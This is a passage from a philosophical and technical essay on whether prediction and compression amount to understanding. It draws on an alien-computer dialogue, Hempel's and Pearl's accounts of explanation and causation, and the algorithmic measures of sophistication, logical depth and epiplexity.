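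Green can do the same. Red suggests telling Green to write programs that would be useful to, say, a big company or a team of scientists. This barely hints at what a hash table is, but someone who succeeds will probably have had to invent one. Blue suggests telling Green to apply a slow calculation to a long list with many duplicates, without repeating any work. This task is more specific, so it would give away more of the answer.

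Suppose the list has a million entries, only 1,000 of them distinct. If Green keeps the answers in an unsorted list and searches it each time, each entry takes about 500 comparisons, or about 500 million in total. A hash table would need only a few comparisons per entry, so Green now has a reason to want a way to calculate where an answer should be. Green could see from the alien computer's memory where the keys went, but not why anyone would want to put them there.

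Green might also sort the answers and find each one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about ten comparisons. That may well be fast enough, in which case Green would finish the task without inventing a hash table. Blue mentions in passing that hash tables might not be necessary.

Red's second moral is that the walls around a phenomenon mostly don't stop us from understanding it. Someone who learns addition for another purpose, without ever touching the calculator, already knows a great deal about what happens inside it, though we tend to think the only way to learn this is to look inside. Red says such knowledge is possible because understanding is largely logical and mathematical.

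That depends on humans and aliens arriving at the same ideas. Blue asks whether J-trees are natural abstractions, meaning concepts that anyone who works on a subject tends to arrive at, and Red replies that we can assume they are, to some extent. The hint about the year 3000 guarantees that humans and aliens share this idea. Without the hint, the aliens might have built their computer for a problem that humans never face, and we could program useful computers for centuries without inventing J-trees. The memory might then be the only place to learn about them.

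Even if Green invents hash tables, Green still has to find out whether the mysterious computer uses them or something else, such as a sorted list. Green can get ideas from work elsewhere, but has to go back to the memory to choose between them, and by then the memory may be very good data.

### Physics as an alien computer

The best reply to the dialogue comes from physics. *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, an online essay whose author agrees with only about half of what Benson-Tilsen says, treats the physical world as an alien computer that people have already decoded. Its workings turned out to be very different from what anyone had expected, with waves, particles, space and time all unlike our everyday ideas of them. Yet according to the essay, physicists learned this mostly through ordinary science, by adjusting old theories, collecting data, and looking into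 whatever didn't fit.

The essay's main example is quantum mechanics. After Max Planck introduced the idea of energy quanta in 1900, physicists spent 25 years working out rules for which orbits were allowed in an atom. The rules mostly agreed with experiment, but everyone admitted they didn't make sense. In the essay's account, Werner Heisenberg then realised that a table of numbers from this theory could be treated as a matrix, a mathematical object with its own rules of multiplication, and this gave a more satisfying explanation of many separate results. The essay calls part of this account "somewhat cartoonish". The general outline is right, but it was Heisenberg's colleague Max Born who recognised the matrices in Heisenberg's calculations.

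This is a serious problem for the argument about search order. Physicists kept ideas because they improved the predictions, long before anyone could make sense of them, and those ideas led to the right theory. The essay also claims that the order of discovery matters surprisingly little in physics. Physicists can start with relativity or quantum mechanics, or with waves or particles, and still reach the same theory. If that were true in general, Green wouldn't need to worry much about starting with the wrong ideas.

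But the history also supports Red in one respect. Work on the data set up the problem, and matrices, a concept from elsewhere, helped to solve it. Mathematicians had developed them in the nineteenth century for quite different purposes, and Born already knew about them.

Physics may also be an unusually easy case. One commenter on *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* points out that physicists have almost unlimited data, can test their ideas by experiment, and can easily check whether a theory is right. The author replies that neural network researchers have even more of these advantages, although what they study is complicated and harder to describe with elegant mathematics. Another commenter thinks physics is easier because its explanations of small parts usually carry over to larger systems, but in biology we can know how single neurons behave and still not know what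 a group of them will do.

Whether data suffice in practice depends on the subject. The history of physics shows that people who study the data can arrive at thoroughly alien concepts. It doesn't show that Green would succeed, because those physicists could do experiments and Green can only watch.

### What a person with only a predictor lacks

Blue notices a flaw in the advice to make a computer useful. Green might find a program that does the job through an automated search, such as Solomonoff induction or training a neural network. That program might use a hash table without Green ever finding out. Red agrees, and says that Green would also need some taste to judge whether an idea is satisfactory.

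Red then considers the claim that a successful predictor is all the understanding there is. Suppose Green trains a model that predicts the next state of the memory from the current one. Red thinks Green would still be missing something. Red's third moral is that understanding has no single test, and Red lists some things that a person who understood hash tables could do. They could build one from scratch, without the records of the memory. They could use the idea elsewhere, for example by inventing another data structure for a different purpose, or by recognising a hash table so different from the original that the trained model predicts it badly. They could also explain it in a few paragraphs to someone else, who could then make predictions too.

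In our example, if Green's model was trained only on runs with a = 1, it may fail completely when the program picks a = 3. Someone who understood the idea would see that only a number had changed. They could also tell a friend to calculate the slot from the key, and to use the next free slot if that one is full. If Green gave the friend a copy of the model, the friend could make the same predictions as Green but would know as little as Green does.

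Someone who equates prediction with understanding can again reply that these tests have observable results, so a predictor trained on enough of the world, not just on one computer's memory, could pass them. That is a fair point about the predictor, but Green could own such a predictor and still not know what a hash table is. Green could ask it for an explanation, but would begin to understand only after reading and following the answer.

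Benson-Tilsen also describes the aim of interpreting a mind as getting "the theory of the program". The phrase goes back to the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that the main thing programmers produce is their knowledge, which he calls their theory of the program, rather than the program's text. Someone who has this theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with and why each part of the program is the way it is, and can see how best to change the program when the requirements change.

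Naur describes a group of programmers who took over another group's compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to extend it. They had the full program text, thorough documentation, and advice from the original group, but several times they proposed changes that made no use of possibilities the design already offered and instead added patches that would have spoiled it. The original programmers saw this immediately and found simpler solutions. Naur concludes that nobody can recover the theory of a program from its documentation alone.

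If Naur is right, Green's problem is even worse than it looks, because a program's text is much easier to learn from than its memory. But Naur claims more than Benson-Tilsen needs. Programmers do take over programs whose authors have left, and many learn to change them successfully, even if their theory of the program differs from the original. Naur's case does support Red's side on the narrower point that a programmer may be able to say exactly what every line of a program does and still not know which changes would fit its design.

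### From computers to minds

Red introduced the alien computer to make a point about minds. Something is an operating system because it manages memory, shares the processor among several programs, and controls their access to devices. Red thinks you would learn far more about how operating systems work from code that does these things than from watching the capacitors, even if the capacitors and the rest of the hardware contain all the information about the system. Similarly, any difference between two states of mind involves some difference in the neurons, but it doesn't follow that studying neurons is the best way to learn about thinking.

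As the equivalent of programming a useful computer, Red recommends trying to think well, watching how one does it, and deliberately changing it. Watching alone isn't enough, because much about human minds hardly varies, and it is hard to tell what something contributes if it is always there. Red compares this to a car, whose parts make more sense once you have swapped them for different ones.

Red thinks even philosophical claims that look mistaken can be useful. For example, a philosopher might say that space is necessarily infinite. Modern physics doesn't require that, but we may learn something about how people imagine space from the feeling that it must be infinite. Perhaps we start from our experience of moving from one place to the next and imagine continuing forever, much as we get the idea of all the numbers from counting.

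The obvious objection to introspection is that people have tried it before, with poor results. Red admits that phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the inside, doesn't seem to have had much success in the past century, and says it didn't seem to take a scientific attitude. Red thinks psychologists "chickened out" because introspection isn't objective. That is unfair to them, because if two people report different things about their own thinking, nobody else can check who is right.

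The analogy with Green is weakest here. When Green programs a computer, Green can see whether the program works and compare one design with another. Someone who changes their own way of thinking has no such reliable way to check whether they have understood the change. Red's advice may therefore be good for Green but not for someone who wants to understand the mind.

Red still says that neuroscience is worthwhile if researchers have good taste and keep aiming to understand the mind, and names Steve Byrnes as an example. A commenter who works on theories of the brain describes what this can look like. In 2021 the commenter spent a day reading about schizophrenia and couldn't make sense of it. A year later, with a better theory, the commenter made sense of it within a day, and doing so also improved the theory.

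The same commenter defends the people who collect and organise observations before a good theory exists. Naturalists before Darwin worked out concepts such as species and life cycles, without which his task would have been much harder. Benson-Tilsen replies that he is suspicious of data that are easy to describe and relate to familiar things, because people choose them for being easy and familiar, and they may be far from what matters. His example is a program that a compiler has translated into simpler instructions. Much of what the translated program contains comes from the compiler and has little to do with the ideas in that particular program.

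The commenter doesn't think the two of them disagree much, if at all. Benson-Tilsen wouldn't ignore the existing data, but he would like researchers to put 50% or 80% of their effort into questioning basic assumptions and studying their own thinking, up from perhaps 2% or nothing now. The hash table gives a good reason to put some effort into finding new concepts away from the data, but much less reason to expect introspection to supply them.

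## The view that an explanation says more than a prediction

Many philosophers of science would say that someone who, like Green, has only a predictor still lacks an explanation. They think explaining a phenomenon requires claims about what exists and what causes what, which predictions alone don't contain, however accurate they are. They developed much of their case while arguing against the theory that explanation and prediction are almost the same thing.

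### Hempel's thesis

The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), held that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. He also allowed statistical explanations, which only make the event probable. One of his examples comes from John Dewey, who took glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles grew from under the rims, stopped, and then shrank back. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped inside, making it expand, and the air contracted when it and the glass cooled. Anyone who knew these facts and the gas laws in advance could have predicted the bubbles.

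On this account, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in what we know at the start. To explain an event, we start from the knowledge that it happened and look for the laws and facts behind it, whereas to predict it we start from the laws and facts and work out the event. Hempel divides this thesis into two claims. He defends the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known the facts in time. He leaves open the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

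Michael Scriven disputed even the claim that Hempel defends. He pointed out that only people who have had syphilis develop paresis, a brain disease, but that few of them do. Syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis, although nobody could have predicted the paresis from the syphilis. Hempel replies that syphilis alone doesn't explain paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains winning the Irish sweepstakes.

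The claim about predictions matters more here because, if it were true, every adequate prediction would also provide an explanation. Hempel himself gives reasons to doubt it. A long record of coin tosses can support a good prediction about the next tosses, but it doesn't explain them. Koplik spots, which are small white spots inside the cheeks, appear early in measles and predict the fever, but we wouldn't say that a patient has a fever because he had the spots. Hempel suggests that the rule connecting the spots and the fever may not be a strict law, since a small local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the disease.

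In the best-known example of this kind, a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Hempel's answer about measles would work here too, because "a storm follows whenever the barometer falls" isn't a strict law. A barometer falls even on a fine day if you pump out the air around it.

That answer doesn't work for the flagpole, a counterexample described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains the length. We can also use the same law to deduce the height of the pole from the shadow, but nobody thinks the shadow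 explains why the pole is 10 metres tall.

Hempel discusses a similar case, in which a pendulum 100 centimetres long takes two seconds to complete a full swing. Either number can be deduced from the other. We are more inclined to say the length explains the period, perhaps because we can change the length at will and the period then changes with it. Hempel isn't convinced, because we can also change the period at will, by changing the length. He concludes that common sense gives no clear grounds for deciding which deductions count as explanations.

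### Two attempts to save the flagpole

Philip Kitcher kept Hempel's idea that explanations are deductions, but he thought a deduction explains only if it follows a pattern from the set that derives the most facts with the fewest patterns of argument. We already explain the sizes of flagpoles, mountains and animals by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions. Replacing the existing pattern with it would let us derive much less, since many objects don't cast a suitable shadow.

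Kitcher's theory is close to Chaitin's idea that we understand by deriving many facts from few assumptions, and it has a problem that also affects program length. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so we can calculate the planets' positions next year from their positions now, or the reverse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Eric Barnes objected that the two patterns of calculation unify the facts equally well, yet we think only the earlier positions explain the later ones. Kitcher wanted his theory to account for our ordinary judgments about causes, so it would not be enough for him to answer that fundamental physics has no preferred direction here.

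Bas van Fraassen answered that the direction of an explanation depends on the context in which someone asks for it. He tells a story about a tower whose builder wanted it to cast a shadow of a certain length, so that the shadow seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied that the builder's desire for the shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself, so the cause still comes before the effect, whatever interests the person asking.

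Salmon's diagnosis is simply that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around. Hempel's conditions leave this out because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, his theory deals only with logical form.

### Deutsch's oracle

In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch imagines that an alien scientist gives us an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any possible experiment but offers no explanations. Instrumentalists, who think that a scientific theory is only a tool for making predictions, should say that from then on we would need theories only for entertainment.

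Deutsch thinks we would need explanatory theories as much as before even if we had an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment. If we gave it a spaceship's design and flight plan, it might predict that the ship would explode on takeoff. To fix the design, we would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. The oracle would replace experiments, but we would still have to invent the theories. Deutsch adds that we already have such an oracle in the physical world, which gives us the result of any experiment we manage to carry out.

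Deutsch makes a partial exception for the weather, where a complete and perfect forecast might satisfy us almost as well as a theory. Real forecasts are incomplete and imperfect, so it helps to know the reasons behind them. He would take more precautions if the forecaster expected wind tomorrow because of a distant hurricane than because of a nearby area of high pressure.

An instrumentalist could try to design the ship by submitting one design after another until the oracle predicts that one will work. But if a design involves 100 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10^30 designs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. It would be cleverer to ask what a team of excellent engineers would write after working on the problem for ten years. That is an experiment too, so the oracle could predict their report. As Deutsch anticipates, we would have to describe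 the engineers accurately enough for the oracle to answer. If we managed that, the report might contain a good explanation, but we, like Green, would still have to understand it.

### The Bayesian reply

Deutsch has also argued that good explanations are hard to vary, because every part of them is needed to explain the phenomenon. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, applies this idea to machine learning and repeats Deutsch's example of the Greek myth that the seasons come from a marriage contract involving the daughter of the goddess Demeter. The myth would explain the seasons no better or worse with any other god in Demeter's place.

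Bayesians who admire Solomonoff induction reply that "hard to vary" means the same thing as "simple". "A god did it" is short only if it makes no specific predictions. To predict actual temperatures, the theory would have to include them or a rule for calculating them, and mentioning the god would then make it longer without improving its predictions. They also point out that theories without a mechanism can lead to deeper ones. Newton's law of gravity did not explain how gravity works, but it helped later physicists find a better theory.

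I think both replies are right, but neither answers the argument from the oracle. The shortest program that fits the data could be a simulation of our whole world, which would be about as hard to understand as the world itself. Some people who side with the Bayesians on simplicity accept this criticism of Solomonoff induction.

Others raise an objection that doesn't depend on how readable the program is. They ask what it means to assign a probability to a program. A hypothesis such as "electrons exist" can be true or false, whereas a program consists of instructions such as "add 1 to register A". Even an equation's mathematical form doesn't determine what the equation is about. "Force equals mass times acceleration" and "power equals current times voltage" have the same form, so physics students have to learn separately what the letters stand for.

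Defenders answer that we should add up the weights of all the programs that describe the same kind of system, because the weight of a single program isn't very interesting. Suppose two kinds of system start with equal weight, and each can start from many different initial states. If the data rule out 99% of the weight for the first kind and 99.99% for the second, the first becomes 100 times as probable as the second. This gives a sensible answer once someone has sorted the programs into kinds. But very different programs can print the same output, like the switch and the counter that both produced 010101, and we can't tell from the output how to sort them.

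The charge matters most where rival theories predict exactly the same observations, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics do. Yudkowsky has defended the many-worlds interpretation partly by arguing that it is simpler. Someone who cares only about predictions has no reason to choose between these interpretations, but anyone who wants to know which is true needs a reason to think that the shorter theory is more likely to be true. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't provide one.

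### Theories with objects in them

A related criticism is that a scientific theory resembles a theory in logic more than a program that prints observations. A theory in logic has objects, questions one can ask about them, and axioms that relate the answers. In Newton's mechanics, the objects are bodies, and we can ask for the position and mass of each body and the force between any two. One axiom gives the gravitational force from the masses and positions, and another gives the acceleration from the force.

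Someone who knows this theory can answer questions about a cannonball or a moon that nobody has ever observed. But the theory is little help in predicting the brightness of one pixel on a laptop screen over the next hour, which is the sort of data Solomonoff induction has to predict. Scientists also create new things to have theories about. Kirchhoff's laws, for example, would have been of little use before people built electric circuits.

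The difference also appears when someone learns a concept from examples. Suppose a teacher labels numbers as prime or not prime, and always mislabels 91, which is 7 × 13. The best predictor of the labels will predict "prime" for 91, while a pupil who understands what a prime number is will say the teacher made a mistake. An ideal predictor might use the correct concept internally and add the teacher's error as an exception, but its output would still be a prediction of the teacher's label.

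Defenders of Solomonoff induction value its precision and its guarantees, and they think it captures the way scientists prefer simple hypotheses and drop those that fail. They don't claim that scientists use it, and they admit that nobody has ever predicted anything with it.

Their more substantial defence is that we can treat the programs as ways of reasoning instead of models of the universe. Just as one program simulates Terence Tao, another might simulate a physicist who knows Newton's mechanics, so the method can match her predictions. But the theory belongs to the simulated physicist, and the method uses only her predictions. She could also wonder whether the world is uncomputable. A program could print "the world is uncomputable", but no program computes such a world, so Solomonoff induction cannot test the idea as one of its hypotheses.

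### Two bits and the direction of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward make the objection more precise by connecting causation with intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value.

Suppose two bits, X and Y, are each 1 half the time and agree 90% of the time. At least three mechanisms could produce such data. X could be a coin toss that Y copies with a 10% error rate, or Y could be the coin toss and X the copy. Both could also depend on a hidden coin, which X copies perfectly and Y copies with a 10% error rate.

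| How the bits arise | See X = 1: chance that Y = 1 | Set X to 1: chance that Y = 1 | Set Y to 1: chance that X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden coin causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three hypotheses predict the same observations, so no amount of passive data can separate them. Each needs about 1.47 bits to record a pair, and a predictor that has found one of them can't improve its predictions by switching to another. But if you set X to 1, the probability that Y is 1 will be 0.9 if X causes Y and 0.5 otherwise.

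Pearl writes P(Y | X = 1) for the probability of Y when we observe that X = 1, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) for the probability of Y when we set X to 1. In his models, each variable has an equation that gives its value from its causes. To predict the effect of an intervention on X, we replace the equation for X with X = 1 and leave the other equations alone. If Y is a fair coin toss and X was a copy of it, this replacement removes the connection between them, and Y remains a fair coin toss.

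Woodward holds that an explanation should let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In his sense, an intervention on X can affect Y only through X. His account rules out explaining a storm by a falling barometer, since pushing the needle down doesn't bring a storm. It also rules out explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow. A taller pole casts a longer shadow, but if you lengthen the shadow by waiting until the sun is lower, the pole stays the same height.

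It also answers Hempel's doubt about the pendulum. He was right that we can change the period by changing the length, but that isn't an independent intervention on the period. If we take the pendulum to the Moon, where gravity is weaker, its period rises to about 4.9 seconds, but its length stays at 100 centimetres.

### Putting the actions into the data

Someone who thinks that prediction is enough can accept all of this and ask for better data. If the record includes people's actions as well as their observations, predicting it means predicting the results of interventions. Suppose X causes Y, and an experimenter repeatedly sets X to 1. Each trial gives on average about 0.53 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that Y causes X. After 20 trials, that comes to about 10.6 bits, or typical odds of about 1,600 to 1 against it. Solomonoff induction would learn the causal direction as it learns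 other regularities in the data.

I think this completely answers the two-bit example, provided someone does the experiments. Deutsch would not dispute it, since his oracle already predicts the result of every experiment. His objection that the oracle explains nothing is therefore separate from the causal one.

The condition about experiments is a restriction, though, because the convergence theorem covers errors only on the data that actually arrive, not on the results of actions that nobody takes. How people choose their actions also matters. If the experimenter secretly looks at Y before setting X, the record may show X and Y agreeing even though X has no effect on Y.

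Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If the agent always decides optimally, the model is exact.

A betting game with our two bits shows the idea behind the proof. The agent bets on the value of Y. Someone forces Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets X to 1. If X causes Y, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.9 × (1 − q), so a good agent bets on 1 until q reaches 4/9 and then switches to 0. If Y causes X, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − q), so the agent should bet on 0 as soon as q is above zero. We can work out the probability the agent is acting on from the value of q at which it switches.

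The theorem assumes that the agent can adapt its decisions to each change, that no single decision is best in every situation, and that the agent's decision affects its payoff but not the other variables on which the payoff depends. It also assumes that the list of variables is given. It holds for almost all environments of this kind, except some finely balanced ones. The recovered model covers only variables that influence the payoff.

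In 2025 Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt proved a similar result about agents whose actions do change their environment. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp 70% of the time. We offer the agent a choice between two goals for the next 100 pulls: that the lamp lights at most k times, or that it lights more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so its choice changes when k is near 70, and we can estimate the probability from that value of k. In general, we can calculate an approximate model of how actions change the environment from the agent's choices, and the model's guaranteed accuracy improves if the agent can handle longer sequences of goals.

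This theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and rules that don't change, and that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. It also assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide range of goals. An agent that is good only at goals one step ahead need not have such a model.

The results support the weaker form of the view that prediction brings understanding, which holds that a good enough system always acquires structure. But they assume success across many changes or goals, which requires much more than accurate prediction of one passive record. They also show only that we can calculate a model from what the agent does. We would need to intervene on a neural network itself to find out how it represents such a model, if it does so in any recognisable form.

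### What experiments leave open

Even complete data from experiments on two variables can leave a causal question unanswered. In one possible world, 90% of patients recover only if they take a drug, and 10% recover only if they don't. In another, 80% recover only if they take it, 10% recover either way, and 10% recover in neither case. In both worlds, 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients recover, so a trial of any size gives the same results.

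Now suppose a treated patient doesn't recover. In the first world, she would have recovered without the drug, and in the second, she still wouldn't have. Her doctor would want to know which is true, but nobody can both give her the drug and withhold it. Pearl puts such questions about what would have happened on a level above seeing and doing.

The reply about better data partly works here too. If a blood test could identify the patients who don't recover with the drug, we could withhold the drug from some of them and see whether they recover. But someone has to think of looking for such a test, and until then the lengths of the two worlds' programs would be the only basis on which an ideal predictor of the trials could favour one world over the other.

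A predictor given only passive observations can predict perfectly and still be wrong about what causes what. The causal objection is much weaker if the predictor also gives the result of every experiment, including those nobody has thought of yet. Even then, rival theories that agree on every experiment differ about what exists, and a person who has the predictor must still find an explanation in it that a limited mind can use.

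## The view that understanding is structure a limited mind can use

Chaitin equates understanding with compression, while some philosophers think explanation is something else. A middle view holds that understanding shortens descriptions, but that only part of a short description counts as understanding. Some of its defenders add that whoever has the description must be able to use that part. Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to measure the part that counts, and philosophers have asked what makes it usable.

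### A coin and its two-part description

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a record of 1,000 tosses contains 800 heads. At one bit per toss, the record takes 1,000 bits. A two-part description first states a model, "heads 80% of the time", and then lists the tosses in a code suited to that model. Each head takes 0.32 bits and each tail 2.32 bits, so the tosses take about 722 bits. Stating the bias takes about 5 more bits, enough to pick one of about 30 evenly spaced values. Halving the spacing would add one bit to the statement of the bias but shorten the list of tosses by less than one bit.

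Only the 5 bits are structure, because they will also help with the next thousand tosses. The 722 bits only record which of these tosses came up heads.

A short total doesn't guarantee this split, as the third row shows (leaving out small fixed costs):

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sequence is equally likely | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Heads 80% of the time | 5 | 722 | 727 |
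| Exactly this record | 727 | 0 | 727 |

The last description is as short as the one above it, but it puts every accidental detail into the model. Choosing the smallest model among those that give the shortest total avoids this. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, trace this idea to a suggestion that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov made at a conference in Tallinn in 1973. They also note that there are generally many ways to separate what is meaningful from what is random. In a painting, the meaningful part could be the scene, the brush strokes or even finer detail, depending on what interests us.

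Choosing one model can also make predictions worse. In another of Vitányi and Li's examples, a coin lands heads either 1/3 of the time, with probability 2/3, or 2/3 of the time, with probability 1/3. The more probable hypothesis gives heads a chance of 1/3, but the best prediction averages the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and gives 4/9. Solomonoff induction always takes the weighted average, so someone who wants to say how the coin works may have to accept slightly worse predictions.

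### How much of the description is structure?

Kolmogorov's structure function shows how the remainder shrinks as we allow more bits for the model. Here a model is a set of possible records, and the remainder is the number of bits needed to pick out the actual record from the set. With no bits for the model, the set contains every sequence of 1,000 tosses, which leaves a remainder of 1,000 bits. With 10 bits, the model can state the number of heads, and picking out one sequence from those with 800 heads takes about 717 bits. After that, each extra bit in the model reduces the remainder by only about one bit, so the curve falls steeply only until the model has captured the structure.

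Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, measures the amount of structure in data. It is the size of the smallest model that, together with the data encoded using it, comes within c bits of the shortest possible description. The record of coin flips has a sophistication of about 10 bits, though its shortest description is 727 bits long. A computer program that was nearly all structure could also have a shortest description of 727 bits, but its sophistication would be much higher.

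The 10 bits here and the 5 bits above differ because a set has to specify the exact number of heads. Such differences are usually small. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) reports that Vitányi compared sets, probability distributions and functions that always give an answer, and found that they divide data in nearly the same way. But if we also allow functions that may run forever, the smallest adequate model has a complexity of about zero for all data, according to *Algorithmic Statistics*. The model can be "run whatever program comes next", with the whole program in the remainder.

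The slack c causes more trouble. In the coin example, a slack of 273 bits would admit the model with no structure at all, since its total is 1,000. Nobody would choose so much slack for a coin, but some strings are sensitive to much smaller changes. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that most versions of sophistication can change greatly when the slack grows by an amount on the order of the logarithm of the string's length, which is about 20 for a million bits. Another version, coarse sophistication, removes the need to choose c by adding to each model's score a penalty for the number of bits by which its total exceeds the shortest total. The result can still depend heavily on the penalty's weight.

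No program can compute sophistication, and *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) explains that it is hard even to approximate, because one has to search simultaneously for a good model and for the shortest way to pick out the data with it. It is also nearly impossible to establish that anything has high sophistication. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that every formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which it can't prove any particular string's sophistication.

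Sophistication ignores how long a program takes to run, which is its most serious fault for the present question. It can't be much larger than the length of the shortest program, so the Mandelbrot set has almost none. Yet Hutter, who had that program, spent years working out why the picture looks as it does.

### How long the program must run

In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed a different measure, logical depth, the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce the data. A row of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. The coin record is shallow too, because its 727-bit description is quick to decode. Data are deep if they have a short description that takes a long time to decode and no quick description of about the same length.

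Depth takes account of computing time, which program length leaves out. If we have a table of results that took a computer a year to calculate, the table saves us a year even if the program is only a page long. But "nearly shortest" again needs a slack constant. Suppose a 500-bit program takes a trillion steps to print some data, and a 590-bit program with a clever shortcut takes a million. With a slack of 50 bits the depth is a trillion steps, and with a slack of 100 it is at most a million.

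Depth also measures work regardless of whether the work produced anything worth understanding. A short program could scramble a number a trillion times and print a long, random-looking result. If there is no shortcut, the result is very deep, but there is nothing in it to understand beyond the scrambling rule.

Finzi and colleagues report that depth and sophistication are closely related, but only on an enormous time scale. The link is the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops. The running time that goes with high sophistication grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A year of computing is almost nothing on that scale, so sophistication is a poor guide to the kinds of structure a scientist could find in a lifetime.

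### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues therefore build a time limit into the definition. Their measure, epiplexity, is meant to capture how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract. Take a source of data X and a time limit T. Among all programs that can calculate probabilities for the data, and generate samples, within that time, find the program P that minimises

length of P + expected value of log2(1 / P(X))

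The epiplexity is the length of the selected program, and the time-bounded entropy is the expected number of bits in the remainder. For 1,000 tosses of our coin, the epiplexity is about 5 bits plus a fixed number of bits for the program, and the time-bounded entropy is about 722 bits. Data that look random only because the observer lacks the time to decode them count as random for that observer.

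One experiment used three elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at each step a cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Under rule 30, it takes its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1. Under rule 54, it flips its own value if either neighbour was 1 and otherwise keeps it.

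The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using datasets of 100 million tokens each. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, because the 48 reversals cancel out and the final row is just the first row shifted. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly with more computing power. Estimated epiplexity was therefore low for rules 15 and 30 and high for rule 54, although rules 30 and 54 are almost equally easy to write down. Without a time limit, all three would have short exact descriptions.

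Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a neural network's loss falls during training. Suppose the loss on four successive blocks of 1,000 tokens is 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.2 bits per token, and then stays at 2. The excess over the final loss adds up to 2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + 200 = 3,700 bits, a rough estimate of how much the network learned. They say that this method isn't rigorous. A stricter one, which counts the bits needed to reproduce the trained network from a teacher network, usually gives a figure several times smaller, though the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring how much structure each one contains.

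The theory guarantees much less than the experiments suggest. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with the length of the data. For a trillion bits, that logarithm is only about 40. The definition has no slack constant, but a small change in the remainder can still change the epiplexity greatly. If a 100-bit program leaves 1,000 bits of remainder and a 600-bit program leaves 499, the epiplexity is 600, but it would be 100 if the longer program left 501.

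More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. In an experiment with rule 54, a network that had to predict the final row directly seemed to learn about moving patterns and their collisions, and its epiplexity rose with more computing power. Above a threshold, a network that could work through the intermediate rows did better, and the estimate suddenly fell. The researchers think this network had probably found the simple rule. They expect such drops to be rare with natural data. Still, an observer who knows the rule and can apply it 48 times arguably understands the automaton better than one with a long catalogue of collisions, so more epiplexity doesn't always mean more understanding. The catalogue is useful to an observer who lacks the computing power for those 48 steps.

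Finzi and colleagues argue that structure learned on one task can be reused on another. They trained models on chess games with the moves written either before or after the final position. The second order is harder because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the models trained on the harder order were much better at judging which side had the better position.

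But it matters which structure a model has learned. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Hongmin Li (2026) built two artificial datasets. In the first, most of each sequence was a rich, repetitive background, and only 10% of the sequences contained the cue needed for a later task. In the second, the background was simpler and 95% of the sequences contained the cue. The first dataset scored higher in all three training runs on a measure meant to reflect total learned structure, but in two of the three, the network trained on the second dataset did better at the task when the background changed.

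This is weaker evidence against epiplexity than it may seem. Li's score depends almost entirely on how low the loss gets, and the final loss reflects the remainder, not the size of the model. Finzi and colleagues also said that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task. But a measure that only counts bits of structure can't identify what the structure is about. The key to the stenographer's shorthand is also a model, and its length doesn't show whether it describes spelling or planets.

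### Compression as the shadow of understanding

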